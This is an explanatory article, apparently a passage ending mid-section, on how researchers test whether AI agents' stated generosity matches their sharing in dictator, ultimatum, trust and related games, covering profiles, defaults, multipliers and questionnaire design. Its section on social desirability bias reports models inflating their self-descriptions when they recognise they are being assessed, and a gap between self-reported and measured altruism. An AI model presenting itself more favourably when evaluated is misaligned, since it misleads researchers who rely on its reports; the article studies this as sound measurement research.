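# Stated generosity and actual sharing in AI agents

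## Traits, agent profiles and allocation games

An AI agent is a language model that makes decisions in a task, under instructions from a developer or researcher. Those instructions often include a profile, which is a passage of text or a list of trait values that describes who the agent is. In the last few years, researchers have had such agents play the games that economists use to study sharing among people, partly to learn whether agents described as generous, in their profiles or by themselves, also divide money generously.

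Suppose an agent's profile contains the words "high generosity". A researcher asks it to rate its own generosity from 1 to 7, and it answers 6. The researcher then tells it that it has 100 dollars and may give any part of it to a stranger. It gives 50 dollars.

This case does not show that the agent's self-report predicts its choices, that the profile changes its choices, or that the agent holds the trait. To test whether ratings predict choices, a researcher would have to collect both from many agents and check whether those with higher ratings pass on more. To test the profile's effect, the researcher would have to compare the same agent's choices with and without it. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that most models split such a sum close to half and half with no trait assigned, so this agent might have given the 50 dollars without the words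 "high generosity". Holding the trait would mean having a disposition that shapes choices across situations, including those where no instruction names it, and a single instructed gift is very weak evidence of that.

A profile can also have a large effect on an agent that holds no trait. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) had agents play Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers divide their time between shared infrastructure and points for themselves. Some agents had profiles with the traits Altruistic, Cooperative, Empathetic, Generous and Selfless, while others had Self-Centred, Selfish, Uncooperative and Machiavellian. The cooperative players put an average of 40.8 time-blocks into the infrastructure, and the selfish players 8.3. This is good evidence that the profile changes choices. But the researchers chose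 "purposefully unsubtle" descriptions so that anyone could guess the right behaviour in advance, and an agent that is merely good at playing its assigned part would produce the same numbers.

### Models, system prompts and temperature

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

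Whoever deploys a model can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the rest of the conversation. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant", which Einwiller and colleagues used as their default. An agent's profile usually goes in the system prompt. The model processes the words "high generosity" as tokens like any others, and they affect its output only by making some continuations more probable.

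Sampling temperature controls how much chance affects which token the program picks. The program divides the model's score for each token by the temperature and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a model puts 80% on "50" and 20% on "40" at temperature 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at 0.5 and about 67 to 33 at 2. At 0, the program always picks the most likely token. A single answer is therefore often one of several that the same agent could have produced, so researchers repeat the question. Einwiller and colleagues gave each model ten wordings of the dictator game, ten times each, at temperature 1.0, for up to 100 answers per setting. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used the probability that each model assigned to each available move instead of sampling answers.

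### The games

In an allocation game, a player divides resources between itself and others under fixed rules. The giving rate is the share of the starting sum that the player passes on. Research on AI agents repeatedly uses five such games, and in each one a player can give for reasons other than generosity.

| Game | Rules | Other reasons to give |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with a second player, who has no say. | Dislike of unequal outcomes; a norm of splitting evenly |
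| Ultimatum | One player proposes a division. The second accepts it, or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. | Fear of rejection |
| Trust | One player sends part of a sum to a second. The experimenter multiplies that part, for example by three, and the second player returns as much as they like. | For the sender, hope of a profit; for the second player, a wish to repay |
| Public goods | Each group member puts any part of a sum into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a number above one but below the size of the group, and shares it out equally. | Expectation that others will contribute; a wish to do one's part |
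| Centipede | Two players take turns with a growing pot. Each either takes the larger share, which ends the game, or passes. | Hope of a larger pot later |

Fear of rejection can make people much less likely to offer nothing. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had the same pool of people divide £10 with a stranger in a dictator game and in an ultimatum game, which differed only in that the stranger could reject the offer. As dictators, 37% gave nothing, compared with only 3% as proposers in the ultimatum game.

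In the trust and public goods games, a player's expected payoff depends on what they expect others to do. If the money sent in a trust game is tripled, a sender with no interest in the other player's welfare should still send some if they expect more than a third of the tripled amount to come back. In the public goods game that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez ran, four players had £10 each and the experimenters doubled the fund, so every pound a player put in returned 50 pence to that player. If all four put in everything, each leaves with £20, but a player who keeps their £10 while the other three put in theirs leaves with £25.

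In Saponara and colleagues' version of the centipede game, the pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn for six turns, and the player who takes gets three quarters of it. Player A can take 30 at the first turn and leave B with 10. If A passes, B can take 60 and leave A with 20. If B passes too, A can take 90, and so on up to 180 for B at the sixth turn. If nobody takes, the players get either nothing or an equal split, depending on the variant. Standard game theory works backwards from the last turn. B does best to take at the sixth turn, so A should take at the fifth, B should take at the fourth, and so on back to the first turn, where A should take at once. Both players then end up with far less than they could have had. But a selfish A can have a good reason to pass. If A plans to take at the third turn, passing at the first is the better choice as long as A thinks there is more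 than a one in seven chance that B will pass as well.

This leaves the dictator game as the cleanest test of the five, since the recipient can neither punish nor repay. However, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez point out that a dislike of inequality would also explain gifts in this game. Someone who wants to help and someone who wants equal outcomes may both pass 50 dollars out of 100. If the stranger already had 100 dollars, only the person who wants to help would still give. Einwiller and colleagues raise the possibility that, for language models, an even split is simply the safe answer.

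### Measuring the weight on another's payoff

Social Value Orientation, or SVO, expresses in degrees how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. The usual instrument is the Slider Measure, which the psychologist Ryan Murphy and two colleagues designed. It has six items. Each offers nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person, and the score comes from the averages of the six choices:

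SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

Suppose someone always picks the most equal option. Their choices, written as (self, other), are (75, 75), (100, 50), (85, 85), (63, 68), (85, 85) and (85, 85). The mean to self is 493/6, or 82.17, and the mean to the other is 448/6, or 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each mean and dividing the other's result by the chooser's gives 24.67/32.17 = 0.767, which is the tangent of about 37.5 degrees. Someone who always takes the most for themselves lands between roughly −8 and 8 degrees. This is a range because one item gives the chooser 85 points whatever they pick, so only the other person's payoff varies.

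Saponara and colleagues give the conventional cut-offs. A person counts as altruistic above 57.15 degrees, cooperative from 22.45 to 57.15, individualistic from −12.04 to 22.45, and competitive below −12.04. In their human sample the most common scores, rounded to whole degrees, were 35 (15% of people), 37 (14%) and 8 (9%). The equal chooser would score 37 and the selfish chooser 8.

Unlike a questionnaire rating, an SVO score records a person's choices, but it can also be made into a profile that instructs an agent how to behave. Saponara and colleagues pasted people's six slider choices into a model's system prompt, along with the resulting angle and label, and added that the model "must act accordingly during other tasks".

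### What people do

Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) pooled more than a hundred dictator experiments with human players. Players gave about 28% of the sum on average, and 64% of them gave something. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a page in a catalogue of replication studies, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found Engel's results robust with one important exception: people give less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient.

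People's traits somewhat predict how they play. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of 51 traits across six games, including the first four in the table and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating and exploiting the other. In games like these, more cooperation is associated with SVO and with Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers fairness towards others even when one could get away with exploiting them. Neither link is strong. The correlations for all 51 traits ran from −.18 to .26, and a correlation of .26 accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. Thielmann and colleagues explain that a trait can affect behaviour only when the game gives people a chance to express it, and that the chance to exploit someone mattered most.

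People are more consistent than these figures might suggest. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of .70 to .80 when the same people play the same game again, and around .40 between different games. For SVO, *Test retest reliability of the SVO slider measure* collects earlier estimates ranging from .79 after one week to at least .66 across monthly sittings. The same paper notes that SVO correlates only weakly with people's reports of their own helpful behaviour.

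It is doubtful whether any of this carries over to behaviour outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez brought 363 people to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, participants filled in a 20-item altruism questionnaire, with statements such as "I have given money to a charity". On the second, they played the games for money. On the third, as they left the laboratory, a research assistant asked each of them to help carry boxes, lend a phone or make a donation. Of 48 correlations between game choices and responses to these requests, one was statistically significant, and the researchers attributed it to chance. Only three of the eight game measures correlated with the questionnaire, none above 0.2.

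The null result at the door is weak evidence against a link, because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and samples that small would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2. But the wider literature points to a link of about that size or smaller. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which the average correlation between laboratory and field was 0.14.

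Their own experiments suggest that a game predicts the behaviour it closely resembles and not much else. A standard dictator game correlated 0.21 with donations to a charity collector whom the same people met days later. Making a charity the recipient did not raise the correlation. When participants also had to earn the money first, it rose by 0.40, and when they also had to hand the money to a person with a bucket, it reached 0.65. None of these changes improved the prediction of whether the same people would look into volunteering. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, still call the question "largely unresolved".

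These numbers are a useful baseline for agents. If an agent's self-rating matches its giving only loosely, that alone does not make it more unusual than a person. However, the altruism questionnaire asks people how often they have done certain things, and an agent that a researcher has just set up has no past donations to count.

### Imaginary money

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez paid participants their earnings from one randomly drawn game. Agent experiments almost never do anything comparable. Saponara and colleagues told their models that the payoffs "determine the earnings of both you and the other player", but there were no earnings and no other player.

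Real payment might not help much. Slumbers and colleagues argue that it is unnatural to motivate language models with money because they have "no natural analog of reward", and that a researcher can instead appeal to an identity or ask them to play a character. If that is right, the profile partly replaces the cash used to motivate people in experiments.

Generosity ordinarily involves giving something up, but an agent that answers "50" in an allocation game with imaginary money gives up nothing. Its choice is therefore close to a second self-report. Comparing the choice with the agent's stated generosity is still worthwhile, since "how generous are you?" and "how do you divide 100 dollars?" are different questions and a model can answer them inconsistently. Comparisons between profiles also remain informative. If an agent passes 50 imaginary dollars under one profile and 5 under another,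 the profile has changed its output. The lack of real stakes most weakens inferences from the game to how an agent would handle a real budget.

It is less clear whether the size of an imaginary sum matters. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o agents played six versions of the prisoner's dilemma with each point worth either 50 or 5,000 dollars. The hundredfold increase changed no choice frequency by more than 0.12, and most changed by 0.02 or less. By contrast, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the size of the payoffs does affect how much agents cooperate, even though nobody collects them.

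## Choosing a task in which generosity would show

Before testing a generous profile, a researcher needs to know how much the agent gives without one. If it already gives close to half, an agent with the profile can look like any other. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to divide 100 dollars with another player. When the system prompt described it as "a decision maker", it gave away 46.4% on average. As "a generous decision maker" it gave 49.1%, and as "a selfish decision maker" 22.1%.

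In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the generous prompt raised giving by 2.7 points, while the selfish prompt, which differs from it by one word (a minimal pair), lowered giving by 24.3 points. The model therefore does respond to profiles, though the researchers might have concluded otherwise if they had tried only the generous prompt. The task lacks headroom, meaning room for the giving rate to rise above the default. In principle the model could have given all 100 dollars, but the word "generous" moved it only to an even split.

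An experiment with low headroom needs many more answers. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points, a researcher needs about 215 answers under each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point difference at the 5% significance level. A handful under each prompt is enough to detect the 24.3-point difference.

Adding a selfish profile only partly solves the problem, because an agent that gives less when told to be selfish may still act no differently when told to be generous. A task in which the agent gives less by default is better. The same Llama model sent only 16.4% of its money in a trust game, which leaves plenty of room for an increase, though sending money in that game can also be a way to get more back.

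### Default giving across models

Einwiller and colleagues measured default giving in eight models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight versions of each, and most models stayed centred on an even split throughout. When models departed from it, they usually gave more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the sum. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the larger share more often than the others.

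Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" had little effect on generosity, except in Mixtral. The long prompts that companies write for their own chatbots sometimes had a large effect. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. The paper also lists Llama among the models that system prompts did not significantly change, so the effect on Llama is unclear. An agent inside a real product may therefore be more or less generous by default than the same model under a one-line prompt.

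Gemini also gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so a preference about money cannot explain the difference. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split in every condition, which makes them a stable baseline but suggests that they might answer 50 to almost anything.

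Not every model splits the money evenly. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 150 queries per condition. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave the other player nothing in the dictator game. But its prompt included the hint that, to leave with as much money as possible, "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount to the receiver". Polachek and colleagues had adapted the prompt from an experiment with people in India that was designed to elicit low offers. DeepSeek-R1 may have followed the hint, so its offers of zero are not good evidence of what it would give under a neutral prompt. Sonnet 4.5 had the same hint but offered an average of 37% in the ultimatum game and even more in the dictator game, where the other player could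 not reject its offer.

A model's default can also change from one version to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports on 25 models playing 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but some of the decline to GPT-5 Nano probably reflects size rather than generation, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cooperating is not the same as giving, but I would not expect dictator-game defaults to be much more stable, so a researcher who upgrades the model should measure the baseline again.

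These defaults are higher than the 28% that people give on average, but some of the gap may come from the lack of real money rather than from greater generosity. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 people, hypothetical choices clustered around the even split more than choices with a real £1 at stake. A replication with 308 people and £5 at stake found the same pattern.

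### Playing the divider or advising one

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, measured the default in ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their game, Player A offered Player B a share of a pot. If B accepted, they split the pot as offered, and if B refused, A kept everything.

Each model was given three versions of the prompt. One asked it to help Player A decide, another told it "You are Player A", and a third, written in the first person, said that a pot "must be divided between us". The table shows the average offers implied by Cook and colleagues' regressions, leaving out the effects of pot size and of asking for a reason, which were mostly small.

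| Model | Advising Player A | "You are Player A" | "Between us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the models recommended offering almost nothing when advising Player A, but offered about half when they were Player A themselves. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's role can strongly influence its behaviour. However, the advising prompt also ends by reminding the model that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points", and the other two prompts contain no such sentence. Recommending a near-zero offer is the correct answer to that instruction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the stated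 goal.

The comparison between the two playing prompts is cleaner because neither states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 44% under one and 16% under the other, so a researcher who used only one would have badly misjudged its default. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised Player A to give away half the pot right after reading that Player A wanted as many points as possible. This is poor advice, and it makes me doubt that their even splits as players reflect much concern for Player B.

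Gemma 3 offers nothing, so a selfish profile cannot lower its giving. This is the opposite of the problem with the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used. However, Gemma 3 is the only model here whose offers changed much when Cook and colleagues gave it personas.

### A utility function that predicts an even split

To describe these choices, Cook and colleagues fitted a utility function based on the 1999 model of inequality aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With a pot of size 1, the value to Player A of offering p is:

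v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

A keeps 1 − p. If A keeps more than half, the difference between the two shares is 1 − 2p, and A loses α per unit of that difference. If A offers more than half, the difference is 2p − 1, and A loses β per unit.

Below an even split, the β term is zero and the function simplifies to (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p. Each extra unit offered costs A one unit of money but reduces the inequality by two, which is worth 2α to A. If α is above 0.5, A therefore gains by raising the offer until p = 0.5. Above that point, each extra unit costs A one unit of money and adds two units of inequality, so the value falls for any β above −0.5 and the best offer is exactly half. If α = 0.6, for example, offering nothing is worth 0.40, a quarter is worth 0.45 and half is worth 0.50. If α is below 0.5, the best offer is zero.

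Cook and colleagues swapped the usual meanings of α and β. In almost all other papers, α is the dislike of having less than the other player and β is the dislike of having more, so their α above 0.5 corresponds to β above 0.5 elsewhere.

The paper reports its estimates as logarithms. Converted back, α is about 1.5 for Phi 4, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, all far above the threshold of 0.5. Llama 4 Maverick has an α of 0.17, which fits its low offers. The human estimates it cites are 0.42 and 0.49. Both are below 0.5, so whichever one is α, someone with average human parameters would keep the whole pot. Many people still give something, partly because these parameters vary from person to person.

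The fitted models also don't predict an offer of exactly half every time. Cook and colleagues assume that the probability of each offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where a larger λ means more randomness. With their estimates for Phi 4, and offers in steps of 10%, the probability is only about 42% for an even split and 22% for an offer of 40%.

The more serious limitation is that the function cannot distinguish a dislike of inequality from a habit of answering "50", since an agent with that habit would also produce a high α. The function also allows an agent to give away more than half only if β is below −0.5, so it cannot sensibly describe models such as Grok 3 mini, which often gave away most of the money.

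### Separating equality from generosity

A multiplier on the gift can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the agent has 100 units and gives g, and the recipient gets m units for each one given. The agent ends with 100 − g and the recipient with mg. Their payoffs are equal when g = 100/(1 + m). Their combined payoff is 100 + (m − 1)g, which rises with the gift if m is above 1 and falls if m is below 1.

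| What the agent does | Gift when m = 0.25 | Gift when m = 1 | Gift when m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes payoffs equal | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Maximises the total | 0 | Any amount | 100 |
| Repeats an even split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Keeps as much as possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At m = 4, an agent that wants equality gives 20 and both players end with 80. At m = 0.25, it gives 80 and both end with 20, which destroys 60 of the original 100 units. In the ordinary dictator game, m = 1, and a gift of 50 is compatible with three of the four rows.

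The table also shows why the giving rate is a poor measure of generosity once m changes. The agent that gives 80 has the highest giving rate in the m = 0.25 column, but it gives because it cannot accept having more than the recipient. An agent that cares somewhat about the recipient's payoff could look selfish in the standard game. If it values a unit for the recipient at half a unit for itself, it keeps everything at m = 1, where each unit given is worth only 0.5 to it. At m = 4 each unit given is worth 2, so it gives everything. Broadly, generosity makes gifts rise with m, a concern for equality makes them fall, and a habit leaves them unchanged.

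Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, ran this test on two OpenAI models. Earlier researchers had seen GPT-3.5 give away half its money and interpreted this as fairness. From the results with the multiplier, Dodivers and Rafai concluded that half was just a focal point for GPT-3.5, a number that stands out as the obvious answer. Altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than a dislike of inequality did.

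A flat response could also come from an agent that maximises the product of the two payoffs, (100 − g) × mg, which is a reasonable way to balance two people's interests. Such an agent gives 50 whatever m is. To rule this out, a researcher can start the recipient with 100 units and set m back to 1. The product is then (100 − g)(100 + g), which is largest when the gift is zero, so this agent would give nothing, while an agent with a habit of splitting evenly would still give 50.

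The multiplier also makes the task harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues told their model to divide 100 dollars and to answer with a whole number x, "where $4x is the amount given to the other player". To equalize payoffs, the model has to solve 100 − x = 4x without writing anything down. If it cannot, it may answer 50 and appear to have no concern for payoffs. A separate question can test whether the model understands the payoffs, such as how much each player ends up with if x is 30 (70 and 120 dollars).

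Cook and colleagues used a different comprehension check, which they call the pie game. Player A divides the pot into two parts and Player B chooses which part to take, so even a selfish A should make them equal. Their models offered close to half, but a model that always answers "half" would also pass this test.

### Recognising the game

Dictator and ultimatum games appear throughout the economics literature, and models are trained on a lot of it. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 to justify an offer of 40%, it cited game theory and wrote that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 defended its near-zero offers by predicting that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both reasons apply to the ultimatum game, but in the game these models were playing, a rejection would have left them with the entire pot.

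In one of Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, wrote that people in studies reject low offers and that proposers tend to offer around 30 to 40%. An agent that answers in this way may be repeating findings from experiments with people, in which case researchers can learn little about its own default from its answer.

One remedy is to disguise the game. Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a foreign exchange problem, in which a trader may offer an institutional buyer a discount on a currency position. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price, so the trader does best by offering nothing, as in the original game. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. In two versions about a landlord who can reduce a tenant's rent, average offers fell from around half in the undisguised game to 22% and 6% for OLMo 2, and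 to 16% and 6% for Phi 4.

Cook and colleagues think disguising the task works at least partly because it steers models away from what they know of the literature. That is plausible, but the disguise also changes the situation. Offering a bank a discount isn't an act of kindness to a person, and a generous human trader would probably offer none. The drop could be a sensible response to a situation that no longer calls for generosity. Cook and colleagues also describe the opposing view of Gui and Toubia, who recommend telling the model what the experiment varies so that it does not guess.

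A disguise is more convincing if the task still has a recipient who would plausibly benefit. A researcher could have the agent divide delivery slots or laboratory time between its own project and a colleague's, with the same payoffs as in the dictator game. Affonso took the smaller precaution of giving the moves in the prisoner's dilemma randomised neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F". This removes the influence of the word "cooperate", although a model could still recognise the standard payoffs.

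### Free amounts and fixed options

In most dictator games the agent can give any amount. This gives a fine-grained measure, but an even split is always available as an easy answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used pots of 5 to 15 dollars and let models give only whole dollars, so the six odd-numbered pots out of eleven could not be split evenly. With 5 dollars, an agent that leans towards an even split has to give either 2 or 3, and its choice shows which player it favours when it cannot treat them equally.

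The alternative is to offer fixed options. *General Social Agents* (2025) draws on older experiments by Charness and Rabin, in which a person chose between two allocations, "Left" and "Right", in six settings with different payoffs. A single choice of this kind shows only whether the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff is above or below a threshold. An agent that prefers 50 each to 60 for itself and 20 for the other gives up 10 units for the other to gain 30, so it weighs the other's payoff at more than a third of its own. Estimating the weight more precisely takes a series of choices with different trade-offs.

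Models may also choose differently when they are given a list of options than when they have to produce their own answer. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide indivisible goods among people who valued them differently, 100 times per problem. The models rarely proposed the allocation that made everyone equally well off, though human respondents often did. When given a list of allocations and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked that allocation.

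This could mean that the menu changed what these models treated as fair, or that finding the equal allocation was too hard for them. I find the second explanation more likely, because working out who should get which goods takes some search. Splitting 100 dollars takes none, so the gap should matter less in a plain dictator game and more once there is a multiplier. Menus carry their own risk if the options have descriptive names. In a pilot by Andric, every model chose the option called "balanced", which left no differences to compare.

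### Reading the decision from the answer

Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer freely, then had the same model convert its answer into the amounts kept and given, or mark it as a refusal. Free answers preserve the model's reasoning, but if the model misreads its own answer, no other judge catches the error. The researchers also dropped refusals and invalid answers. This does little harm if such answers are rare and equally common across conditions, but if an agent refuses more often under a selfish profile, the remaining answers will make that profile look less selfish than it is.

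Polachek and colleagues asked only for a number, yet they still lost about 16% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's dictator-game answers, keeping 1,256 of 1,500. They lost none from most of the other models.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the average gift from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. This takes little compute and removes random variation, but the average can be an amount the model would never give. If a model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 50, for example, the average is 25. Llama 4's offers in Cook and colleagues' experiment did cluster around both zero and half. The method also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, so the result may not apply to an agent that does.

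A simpler mistake is to confuse the amount given with the amount kept. Both amounts are 50 in an even split, so the mistake can go unnoticed in the baseline and then reverse the result once a profile moves the agent to 20 or 80. Prompts should define the number explicitly, as Zhang and colleagues' prompt does.

### How many wordings and repeats

Repeating one prompt shows how much the agent's answers vary by chance, but it shows nothing about how they would change with different wording. Suppose the agent's average gift varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and answers to the same wording vary by another 10. With W wordings and R repeats of each, the standard error of the overall average is:

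√(10²/W + 10²/(W × R))

Repeating one wording 100 times gives a standard error of about 10 points. Ten wordings repeated ten times each, as in Einwiller and colleagues' design, give 3.3, and a hundred wordings used once each would give 1.4. For a fixed number of answers, adding wordings is nearly always better than adding repeats, provided the wordings really are equivalent.

A researcher comparing profiles should use the same wordings for each one. Differences between wordings then largely cancel out, unless a profile works better with some wordings than with others. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether behaviour under one description of a game predicts behaviour under another.

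### Checklist

- Measure giving without a profile, using the exact model version and the full system prompt that the agent will have.
- Plot the answers as well as averaging them, and look for separate clusters at zero and half.
- If the default is close to half, change the task before adding a generous profile.
- Run the game with multipliers of 0.25, 1 and 4, and once with a recipient who already has as much as the agent.
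- Ask separately what each player would receive from a given choice.
- Remove any sentence that tells the agent to maximise its own payoff, or keep it in every condition.
- Include at least one version of the task that does not resemble a textbook game but still has a recipient who benefits.
- Use ten or more wordings, the same ones for every profile, and report refusals and invalid answers for each profile separately.

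## Asking an agent how generous it is, and checking the answer

When a task lets an agent choose how much to share, a researcher can compare its choices with its description of itself. Researchers usually get this description from a questionnaire. The agent rates statements about itself, and the researcher turns the ratings into a score.

### Rating scales and word associations

Most of these questionnaires consist of Likert items, statements that the respondent rates on a numbered scale of agreement. The Big Five Inventory, for example, measures five broad personality traits with 44 items, each rated on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". *AI Psychometrics* uses it to profile the personalities of several language models.

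Of the five traits, agreeableness is closest to generosity, since it covers kindness and cooperation. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the agreeableness scores of three OpenAI models that took the inventory 20 times each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5, about 0.8 human standard deviations above the human mean of 3.66. These scores are too close together to show which model is the most generous.

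High scores may also come from a habit of agreeing with any statement. Questionnaire designers guard against this with reverse-coded items, where agreement counts against the trait. For *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) wrote a 15-item altruism scale for language models, with ratings from 1 to 7. Three of the items are reverse-coded, such as "it is enough for people simply to avoid harming others". Andric subtracts the ratings for these three from 8 before averaging.

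A researcher who looks separately at the 3 reversed items out of 15 can detect a habit of agreeing, but those items do little to correct the average. A model that answers 6 to everything has a mean of (12 × 6 + 3 × 2)/15 = 5.2, which becomes 0.70 under Andric's conversion to a 0 to 1 scale, (mean − 1)/6. A model that answers 7 to everything gets 0.80. If half the items were reversed, both would get 0.50.

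Word-association tests try to avoid self-description altogether. In the Implicit Association Test for people, psychologists time how quickly someone sorts words under different pairings, and treat faster sorting as a sign of a stronger mental link. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric had them sort 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest" and scored the result as:

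bias = P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1

A model that puts 15 of the 16 positive words under "other-interest" and 14 of the 16 negative words under "self-interest" scores 0.94 + 0.88 − 1, or about 0.81. The positive words include "generous" and "selfless", and the negative words include "greedy" and "self-serving". A model can sort these words correctly just by knowing what they mean, so a high score is mostly evidence of vocabulary. Andric concedes that the test measures explicit associations between words, not unconscious attitudes.

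### Answers that make the model look good

People tend to answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Language models do this too, and do it more when the prompt makes clear that someone is assessing them.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a fresh conversation for each batch. GPT-4's agreeableness averaged 3.64 out of 5 when it saw one question at a time and 4.41 when it saw 20 at once. Across the five traits, its answers moved in the desirable direction by 1.20 human standard deviations. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

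Larger batches also contain more of the model's own earlier answers, but a tendency to stay consistent with them can't explain the whole shift. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as a batch of five, even when it saw only one question. A tendency to agree with every statement can't explain the whole shift either. When Salecha and colleagues reversed all the items, the shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, which is still large.

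Those models date from 2023 or early 2024. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented characters with known personality scores and filled in a questionnaire twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly improved every model's scores on all five traits.

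Okada and colleagues then paired the same 60 statements, matching statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable. The model had to say which statement in each pair described it better, so it could not make itself look good through its choice. Only 4 of the 45 comparisons remained significant. The paired version recovered the characters' true scores somewhat less well, but it also collected only 30 answers, compared with 60 for the rating scale.

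Okada and colleagues told the models to fake, so their experiment shows how much faking can distort scores on a rating scale, but not how distorted the scores are in ordinary use. Their remedy should still work for generosity. A researcher could pair "I share what I have with strangers" with an equally admirable statement about something else, such as "I finish what I start", and ask the agent to choose the one that describes it better, so that it couldn't claim both virtues.

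The bias can also hide a model's traits. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models avoid reporting less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but express them in answers to indirect prompts.

### Andric's comparison of 24 models

Andric gave 24 models from nine providers the altruism scale, the word-association test and a set of choices. The choice task had 17 scenarios with two options each, one better for the person choosing and one better for someone else. In one scenario, a friend has 100 dollars and can keep it all or donate it all. In another, the options are to keep 10 dollars or split it evenly and anonymously. Others concern a free Saturday, a promotion and a drowning stranger. Andric told the models that they were advising a friend, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and presented the options in random order. Each model answered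 every scenario and every questionnaire item three times, at a temperature of 0.1.

On the word-association test, every model scored well above zero, with an average of 0.87. On the questionnaire, the average was 5.65 out of 7, which converts to 77.5%. In the scenarios, the models picked the option that helped someone else 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference between the last two figures the calibration gap:

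calibration gap = self-reported altruism − measured altruism

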